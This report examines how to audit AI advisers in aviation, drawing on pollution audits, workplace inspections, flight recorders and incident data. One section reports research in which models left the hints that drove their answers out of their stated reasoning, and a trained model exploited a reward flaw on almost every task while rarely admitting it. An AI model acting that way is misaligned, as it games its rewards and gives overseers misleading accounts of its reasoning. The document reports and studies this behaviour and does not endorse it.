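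Buying AI reviewers from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The test included many pairs on which people themselves disagreed, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the exact figures may not apply to auditing an aviation system.

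Measuring the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't show how many faults a larger group will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between any two reviewers' misses. If the correlation comes from faults that every reviewer is certain to miss, nine reviewers together miss 4.6% of faults. If it arises because faults vary gradually in difficulty, they miss 0.9%.

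### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander think auditors of AI agents should report how independent they are on three scales, instead of simply calling themselves independent.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The system itself, which supplies its own account |
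| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a signed log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Only someone who can break the protected computing environment that produced the records |

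The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's auditor who used the adviser's model to check the adviser's own account of its decisions would get 0. A human who repeats a check counts as sharing no components with the AI, although people and AI can still find the same faults hard to detect.

Ghanem and Al-Bander explored what the scales imply by modelling audits of an AI agent that matches a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries. In one case, an internal audit team used a second agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs. In the model, this audit had a 5.9% chance of finding and reporting a fault that the first agent had missed, if the fault was one of the two kinds that such logs could reveal. For the other two kinds, including an operator's later changes to the log, the chance was zero.

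Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the 5.9% comes from a model whose parameters they chose. They assumed that 90% of an agent's misses come from causes it shares with the other agent, which leaves a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches what the first one missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which gives 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out any testing by the human auditors themselves. It also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would score very well.

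In the model, auditors also benefit more from using different AI from the audited agent than from working for a different employer. An internal team with different AI and tamper-evident records finds and reports at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family, with similarly protected records, finds and reports only 8.9% of most kinds. This ranking depends on the assumption that internal teams report 60% of their findings. If commercial pressure cut that to 10%, the internal team's figure would fall to 8.6% and it would lose its advantage.

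The third scale, like a hash chain, concerns only alteration, not completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and fingerprinted each page. For 74 addresses, the software stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Those fingerprints were correct, and the company could have signed them and had them witnessed, but they might have covered only the beginning of each file.

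They propose attaching three statements to every important record: whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The adviser's log entry listed twelve radar tracks but not the number of aircraft in the sector. If the entry had also given the number of aircraft known to the radar system, with a reason for each one missing from the adviser's inputs, an auditor could have spotted the gap.

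## What controlled experiments have found

How much auditors report depends partly on who they work for. Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume the size of this effect in their model, but economists have measured it in factories. None of the experiments on audits and inspections were about AI.

### Auditors the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years with the same factory and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while carrying out an honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

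Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
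- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. The table shows how many readings of dust from boiler chimneys were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

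| Factories | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

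About six months after the last audits, the new rules had reduced the factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overall effect came from a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% nearly halves it.

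The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because they had more reason to fear the consequences of an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

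Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but no comparison group had the other rules without it. The experiment was also too short to rule out that the people repeating the measurements would eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat acted on the results. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015.

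Sending more inspectors achieved much less. In a parallel experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Regulators were already concentrating on the factories they expected to pollute most, visiting some of them ten times a year. Using a model, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

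### Inspections and injuries

The Gujarat experiments measured emissions rather than the illness or deaths that emissions can cause. Studies of workplace inspections have counted injuries, comparing workplaces that had an inspection with others that didn't. The inspectors in these studies work for the government and can order changes.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true reductions could be as small as about 2% and 8%, respectively. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) added that the decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

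The researchers counted workers' compensation claims because employers' injury logs could have been misleading. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when the federal government fined a few large factories for poor record-keeping and the injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled. An air traffic control centre that starts logging incidents properly after an audit could look more dangerous for the same reason.

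Levine compared the California study to a clinical trial, but a Department of Labor review classes it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". It does so because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group from firms of similar size in the same industry and region, and because inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The department's assessment seems right, since random selection guarantees a fair comparison only between the firms that were selected and those on the same list that were not.

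The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, used a real lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

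That 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and 24% of those not selected were inspected within the next three years anyway. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

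Other methods give less consistent answers. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list. Near that cutoff, an inspection reduced the injury rate by about 20%. But Li and Singleton also mention a 2016 Department of Labor evaluation that used a similar method on a single year of data and found small effects that could have been due to chance. They got much the same result when they restricted their own data to that year. The department's sample was not tiny, as that part of its *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* covered 7,045 workplaces.

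Together, these studies show that inspections probably prevent some injuries, perhaps a few percent to 10 percent of them. The studies provide little evidence about private auditors, who can't fine anyone.

### What separate teams miss together

The repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed false readings because pollution is easy to measure again. A second check is less useful when both teams find the same parts of the job difficult.

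In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

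A later analysis of the faults found that the programmers had made errors on the same awkward cases, sometimes through quite different mistakes. Keeping them apart had stopped them from copying each other, but they all still had to solve the same hard problem. That shared difficulty causes the correlated misses that make nine similar reviewers only about as useful as two.

The experiment used small programs written by students, and reviewing a design is a different task from writing code, so the tenfold excess shouldn't be applied to audit teams. But it would be unwise to assume that two teams with similar training miss different hazards just because they worked separately. A second team can still help a lot. In the experiment, the least reliable program failed more than 9,000 tests, and on most of those tests all the other programs were right.

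Teams that assess the risks of the same system can produce very different results. In the European project ASSURANCE, which Lauridsen and colleagues described in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant, and their estimates of how often a given accident would happen differed widely. Teams that ranked accidents by probability agreed fairly well on the order, but ranking them by consequences alone could lead to completely different conclusions about which mattered most.

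Hazard lists can differ just as much. In a study that Shebl and colleagues reported in 2009, two groups in British hospitals used failure mode and effects analysis to examine how staff used the same two antibiotics. In this method, a team goes through a process step by step and lists what could go wrong. Only about 17% of the failures the groups identified appeared on both lists. The comparison shows that a careful team can follow a recognised method and still leave out many failures that another team would list, though two groups are too few to establish a typical rate of agreement. Neither study involved AI.

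The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 20 hazards in the invented air traffic adviser, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so perhaps it found half of all the hazards, which would put the total at 40. Together the teams listed 30, leaving about 10 undiscovered. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the teams work independently, so if they tend to miss the same hazards, more than 10 remain. A large overlap may mean that the lists are nearly complete, or only that the teams had the same training.

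### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a decision log can store that text. An investigator might use it to learn about missed hazards, but it is useful evidence only if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mentioned what had influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so an honest account should have mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

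The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the tasks, but in most test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Newer models have replaced the two tested, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. On harder problems that require a model to work through several steps in writing, the text may be a better guide to what it did. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a logged explanation as a finding about what caused the model's output. If the air traffic adviser had displayed "turn right to avoid weather", the log would prove only that the controller saw those words.

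### From a log to a cause

Chen and colleagues could identify the effect of a hint because they asked each question twice. A log of the near miss contains only one run. It records that the freighter's radar position was 22 seconds old and that the adviser suggested a right turn, but both could be true even if the old position didn't cause the suggestion. To establish the cause, an investigator needs to know what the adviser would have suggested with an up-to-date position, which no log could contain because it never happened.

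A replay with one input changed can supply it.

| Change to the inputs | If the adviser repeats the turn | If it suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| None | The replay works | The record or the rebuilt system is incomplete |
| Freighter moved to its true position | The old position alone doesn't explain the turn | The old position made the difference |
| Freighter moved and weather map corrected | The cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training data | At least one of the two errors mattered |

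The last row is there because changing one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the weather map was wrong too, and either error was enough to produce the turn. Correcting the freighter's position or the map alone wouldn't change the suggestion, so an investigator who tried only those two replays would wrongly rule out both errors.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method for assigning responsibility for harm in groups of AI agents and robots. It finds the smallest set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and reruns the system to check. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the harm, each gets a responsibility score of one half. The method can also assign responsibility to an agent for something it failed to send, such as an order to stop, but assigns none to an agent whose harmful command never took effect.

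Reading the log without a replay seems to be a poor way to find the cause of a failure. Du and Chen cite the Who&When benchmark, in which AI judges use the records to try to work out why a group of agents failed at a task. The best judges named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. On groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error was about a third of the judges'. Audita also found the causes that Du and Chen had planted in incidents modelled on robot accidents. When an incident was a genuine accident, it assigned no blame, whereas the judges always named someone.

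These results are promising, but Du and Chen built the incident benchmark themselves and knew the right answers. Their guarantees also require that the system can be rerun exactly and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. A control room wouldn't meet the second condition, because a controller may act on something a colleague says across the desk.

Exact reruns are hard to get. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off. The model produced 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then began to diverge. After the lab changed the software so that other requests on the server couldn't affect the calculation, the model produced the same text every time. A new graphics chip or software version can also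 alter the results. The control centre should therefore begin by repeating the replay in the table's first row several times. If the suggestion varies while the inputs stay the same, a different suggestion after moving the freighter might not be due to the move.

An exact replay can be misread. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning it unchanged can't reveal its influence, however important it was. Mahale describes a zero result from such a rerun as the absence of a measurement. The adviser's weights are frozen, so the engineer has to change its inputs to learn about the cause.

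Mahale also addresses effects that cancel out, as the retrieval step's sometimes did in the artificial four-step chain. An engineer can find the retrieval step's direct influence by changing what it retrieved while forcing the later step to act as it originally did. But once the retrieved information had changed, the later step would have acted that way on its own only one time in ten, so the calculation described a rare situation.

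A replay can show whether the old radar position changed the advice, but not how the controller would have responded to different advice. If the adviser had received the freighter's true position and suggested a left turn, the controller might have accepted it, refused it or asked a colleague. Whether the old position caused the near miss also depends on that response, which an investigator can only estimate, for example by putting other controllers in a simulator.

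### What carries over to AI in aviation

Aviation authorities could copy most of the Gujarat design. The regulator would choose the adviser's auditor, a common fund would pay a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the work. This should work well for anything both teams can measure, such as how close two aircraft came after a controller accepted a suggestion. It would help less with matters of judgment, where the second team could offer only another opinion. The regulator would also have to act on bad reports, since the Gujarat factories that cleaned up were mainly those facing severe penalties.

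Airline accidents are too rare for researchers to repeat the injury studies with them. If audits prevented 9% of accidents, the same share as in the 2023 OSHA estimate, researchers would need about 1,850 accidents in the unaudited group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. At one accident per two million flights, that would require 3.7 billion flights, plus about as many in the audited group.

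Counting smaller errors would make a trial possible. In the earlier example's worst case, 30 of the adviser's wrong suggestions got past controllers each year. At that rate, a three-year trial would record enough errors to compare 21 audited control centres with 21 unaudited ones. This estimate assumes that error counts vary only by chance, but real centres differ, so a trial would probably need more of them. The researchers should count the errors automatically from flight paths, because the centres' own incident reports might become more complete after an audit.

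## What recorders and incident reports have shown in service

Experiments on audits and inspections are rare, but there are decades of data from service. Flight recorders are the model for AI decision logs, so their history gives some idea of how those logs will perform. An airliner normally carries a flight data recorder, which stores values such as speed, altitude and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds in the cockpit. The recorder figures below come from aircraft without AI.

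### How often the data survive

When recorders work, they can answer questions that no other evidence could. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and search teams took almost two years to find its recorders. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the information on them was crucial to the French investigators' conclusions.

EASA's *Amendment of requirements for flight recorders and underwater locating devices* (2013) gives figures from a database of accidents and incidents between 2003 and 2012. Investigators recovered all the data from 121 of 128 flight data recorders with solid-state memory, but from only 13 of 20 that used magnetic tape. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the database covered 8,628 large aeroplanes and only 203 of the entries named the type of flight data recorder. People may have filled in that field mainly when the recorder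 mattered to the investigation.

Airlines replaced tape sooner in the recorders whose data they used. In one country's 2011 survey, 18% of flight data recorders still used tape, compared with 29% of voice recorders. EASA explains that airlines analyse flight data routinely, while European rules bar them from using voice recordings for anything except safety investigations. This suggests that a control centre would look after the air traffic adviser's log better if its staff used it every week.

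Many smaller aircraft have no recorder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked at accidents between 2005 and 2020 that killed the crews of turbine-powered aircraft in private or charter use, and found that 83% of the aircraft had no recording equipment.

Even complete data can be hard to read, because a flight data recorder stores raw numbers and investigators need documentation from the company that installed it to convert them into knots or degrees. EASA's *Installation and maintenance of recorders* (2019) mentions cases in which incomplete or inaccurate documentation delayed the analysis by weeks or months. Ireland's accident investigators, the AAIU (2025), sent EASA a recommendation on recorder data, and EASA replied in January 2026 that it knew the issue well and had dealt with it in the 2019 proposal. The adviser's log could become unreadable in the same way if nobody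 kept the description of its fields for version 3.2.

### Why voice recordings go missing

Investigators lose voice recordings more often, usually because the recorder is designed to keep a fixed length of sound and overwrite the oldest part for as long as it has power. A major crash normally cuts the power, which preserves the recording. After a near collision, the aircraft flies on and lands, so someone has to remember to switch the recorder off before it overwrites the event.

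EASA estimated that overwriting hindered about a quarter of investigations involving European airliners with a voice recorder. Longer recordings had hardly helped. Between 2007 and 2011, investigators lost relevant sound from 7 of 27 recorders that kept 30 minutes and from 7 of 31 that kept two hours. EASA's explanation is that investigators had begun to look into serious incidents more often, and aircraft usually keep flying after such incidents.

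*Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing* (Cookson, 2025) covers 92 accidents and incidents on passenger flights from 2014 to 2024 in which the cockpit voice recordings were missing. In 48 of them, nobody switched the recorder off promptly after landing, or the investigators heard about the event too late. The rest of the flight outlasted the recorder's memory in only 12. After a near collision in Germany in 2016, the airline's technical division overruled a captain who wanted to save the recording. In New Zealand, an aircraft's circuit breakers had been pulled to protect the recording, but maintenance staff reset them. Because Cookson chose only events with missing recordings, the study doesn't show how often recordings are lost.

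NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) gives an example of how such a loss can limit an investigation. In October 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188 didn't speak to air traffic controllers for an hour and 17 minutes and flew past their destination. The pilots blamed distractions in the cockpit. The flight continued for more than two hours afterwards, but the recorder kept only 30 minutes, so the NTSB couldn't determine what had distracted them or why the distraction lasted so long.

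European and American regulators have responded by requiring cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio. The table combines the dates in the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) and *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The American rows cover only aircraft that must carry a voice recorder.

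| Where | Aircraft | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | New aircraft over 27,000 kg | January 1, 2021 |
| United States | New aircraft in scheduled airline service, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | May 16, 2025 |
| United States | Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | February 2, 2027 |
| United States | New private and charter aircraft under 27,000 kg | February 2, 2029 |
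| United States | Existing aircraft in scheduled airline service, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | May 16, 2030 |

Congress set the 2030 deadline in a May 2024 law, and the FAA says it can enforce it without writing another rule. On a new aircraft, the longer-duration recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Buying one for an existing aircraft costs at least around $25,000.

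Pilots and their unions objected that longer recordings could be misused or used to discipline them, and some warned that crews would talk less freely. Existing rules stop the FAA from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. But the agency says it has no authority over what airlines do with recordings they own, so the rules leave much of the objection unanswered.

The new recorders would have saved the sound from all 12 long flights in Cookson's study, provided someone switched them off promptly after landing. They wouldn't have helped in San Francisco in July 2017, when an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. That jet made eight more flights, totalling 41 hours, before the airline secured its data. The control centre can keep the adviser's whole log, but someone still has to make sure that routine deletion or a software update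 doesn't remove the evidence.

### Jeju Air and the missing four minutes

Giving a recorder a longer memory does not help if it loses power. On December 29, 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216 hit birds while approaching Muan in South Korea. The crew broke off the approach, landed from the other direction without lowering the wheels, and ran into an embankment beyond the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, just before the crew's distress call, so they did not record the final approach or the landing.

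EASA's 2019 proposal listed nine cases since 1996 in which a flight data recorder stopped because the aircraft lost its normal electrical power. The gaps lasted from less than a minute to 19 minutes. A backup battery for the recorder alone wouldn't prevent these gaps, because the equipment that collects the data also needs power, often more than the recorder does. EASA decided against requiring backup power for flight data recorders. It argued that the gaps had not prevented investigators from finding the root causes, so the effect on safety was low.

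One case on EASA's own list casts doubt on that argument. The recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped before its fatal dive in 1997. Indonesian investigators said they couldn't determine the cause, while American investigators thought a pilot had probably crashed the aircraft on purpose. Backup power is easier to provide for voice recorders, and the United States already requires it on newer aircraft. The Jeju Air jet was built in 2009, before that requirement took effect.

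In August 2026, South Korean police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials over the crash, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). Working recorders in the cockpit would have shown little of whatever those officials did or failed to do.

### Air India and the missing reason

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost thrust seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's investigators published a preliminary report a month later. According to the recorded data, the two engines' fuel control switches went from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. The switches returned to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff, too late for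 the engines to recover.

The recorders therefore established what happened to the switches and when. The preliminary report didn't identify which pilot asked the question, who moved the switches, or whether anyone did so deliberately. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had reached its final stages. According to a court filing, investigators had transcribed the voice recording and conducted a "psychological autopsy", though the filing didn't specify whose. A psychological autopsy is an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from sources such as records and interviews.

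More recording would answer only part of the question. The NTSB has called for cockpit cameras for 20 years, but the FAA doesn't require them in airliners. A camera might have shown whose hand moved the switches, but not necessarily why. When the people involved survive, investigators can ask them. EASA considers interviews and voice recordings complementary, because a recorder preserves words and alarms accurately, while pilots can describe where their attention was. An investigator of the adviser's near miss would also need to ask the controller about the 2.3 seconds before they accepted the turn.

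### Whether routine monitoring prevents accidents

Airlines use flight data monitoring to find problems in recorded data, such as approaches that are too fast, before they lead to accidents. International standards have required monitoring programmes for large airliners since 2005, although the programmes remain voluntary in the United States.

The evidence that recorders and incident reports prevent accidents is weak. Airlines can point to unsafe trends they found and corrected, but most of the published results are their own counts before and after a change. Suppose an airline finds that 4% of its approaches to one airport are too fast. It retrains its pilots, and the next year the figure is 2%. The training may have worked, but if the airline picked that airport because its figure was unusually high, the figure would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Pilots may also have learned to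 stay just below the speed that triggers an alert. Even if they are flying more slowly, the figures don't show how many accidents the airline has avoided.

Comparing airlines with and without monitoring is difficult because those that volunteer for it may already be safer. Where every airline must have a programme, there are no airlines without one to compare, although the quality of the programmes can vary. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* proposes changes to improve how airlines carry out their programmes, which suggests that requiring a programme hasn't been enough.

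Road studies provide better evidence, though they didn't involve AI either. Wouters and Bos (2000) studied 840 vehicles in company fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands, 270 of them with data recorders. The recorders reduced accidents by an estimated 20% relative to similar fleets, though the researchers didn't assign the recorders at random. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two American trucking companies that used cameras and coached drivers on risky events. Such events fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no comparison group, but the cameras had been recording for several weeks before the coaching began, so recording alone probably didn't cause the improvement. Airline pilots have more training and closer supervision than most drivers, so these percentages may not apply to them.

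### Reports on AI medical devices

Much of the evidence on AI systems in service comes from medicine. Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that their devices may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again.

Babic and colleagues (2025) studied 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and linked 943 of these reports to them. Almost all of the reports concerned a handful of products, so most of the devices had none. That could mean that those devices worked well or that nobody noticed their errors. If a program misses a stroke on a brain scan and the doctor misses it too, the doctor has no reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues also found that many reports lacked basic information and that the FDA's categories were a poor fit for problems such as drift.

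It is often unclear from a report whether the AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports and traced most of the problems to the device, often to the data it received. Problems with how people used the devices were much rarer but about four times as likely to harm someone. Reporting habits may exaggerate this difference, because people are more likely to report an error that causes harm.

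Recalls are a second source of evidence. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that the evidence before approval did not reveal some faults that soon became apparent in use. But a recall happens only if someone finds the fault and acts on it, so a device without recalls isn't necessarily safer than one with several.

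### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this margin, the data would omit crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a crash involving driver assistance if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, minor crashes became reportable only if they caused more than $1,000 of property damage. These changes reduce paperwork but make it harder to compare figures from before and after June 2025, because a fall in reported crashes could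 come entirely from the new thresholds.

A more basic problem is that crash counts depend partly on how companies learn of crashes. In the first figures, which covered about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers might not hear about a crash unless a customer complained. NHTSA warns that the figures don't account for the number of vehicles or the distance they drove. Several companies may report the same crash, and they can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their reports confidential. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

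The data are much more useful when combined with the distance driven and a fair comparison. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence of a safety benefit, although Waymo supplied the mileage. It provides little evidence about deaths alone, because 56.7 million miles are far too few to assess them.

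### From reports to rates

A similar calculation for air traffic advisers shows how misleading a simple count can be. All the figures are invented.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported dangerous suggestions | 40 | 10 |
| All suggestions | 4 million | 500,000 |
| Reports per million suggestions | 10 | 20 |
| Share of dangerous suggestions that someone reports | 80% | 20% |
| Actual dangerous suggestions per million | 12.5 | 100 |

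Adviser A has four times as many reports, but B makes dangerous suggestions eight times as often. To decide whether either is worth using, the control centre would also need to know how often controllers give dangerous instructions without an adviser. If the rate were 60 dangerous instructions per million in similar traffic, A might improve safety and B might reduce it.

Public data on AI incidents rarely contain all these numbers. The share of events that go unreported is especially hard to find because nobody has a list of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator that relied only on automatic alerts would have missed many of these or learned of them later.

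There is no agreement on what to count as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, which mature high-risk industries routinely use as a source of information. They also ask whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many. If version 3.2 gave the same bad advice in 30 control centres, a database could list one faulty model or 30 dangerous suggestions. An engineer deciding what to repair needs the number of faulty models, while an authority deciding whether to suspend the adviser needs to know how many dangerous suggestions it made.

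## Whether audited organisations are safer

Airline accidents are easier to compare than AI incidents because they are hard to hide and analysts know roughly how many flights each airline made. Researchers can therefore compare the accident rates of airlines that have passed an outside audit with those of other airlines. But these audits were not assigned at random, as they were in some of the experiments on pollution and workplace safety, so other differences between the airlines may explain the results. Apart from one law on hiring software, the evidence is about organisations in general, not AI.

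### Airlines on the audit registry

IATA, the airlines' trade association, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline manages and controls its operations. Airlines that correct the problems the auditors find go on a public registry. In January 2026 the registry listed 450 airlines, which operate about 80% of the flights in IATA's data. The table gives accident rates from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), except for the last figure, which is calculated from IATA's totals.

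| Accidents per million flights | Registered airlines or IATA members | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| Registry, 2021–25 | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| IATA members, 2025 | 0.72 | 3.09 |
| IATA members, jets only, 2025 | 0.70 | about 2.2 |

Each group in the five-year comparison had roughly 100 accidents or more, so chance can't explain the gap. Most of the accidents killed nobody. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which eight were fatal. Many of the 51 were tail strikes or landing gear failures.

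IATA treats the lower rates as support for standardised oversight, but it runs the audit and has an interest in that conclusion. As with voluntary flight data monitoring, the airlines that seek an audit may already be safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that well-funded airlines and struggling ones each make 10 million flights a year in total, and that the first group has one accident per million flights and the second has three. Suppose also that the audit has no effect, and that audited airlines make 90% of the well-funded group's flights and 20% of the struggling group's. The audited airlines would then have 15 accidents in 11 million flights, and the rest would have 25 in 9 million, which is about twice the rate.

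Accident rates also vary by region and aircraft type. African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–25, compared with 0.18 for North Asian airlines. The rate was 3.70 for turboprops and 0.98 for jets. IATA notes that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, though its figures imply that turboprops made fewer than half of those airlines' flights in 2025.

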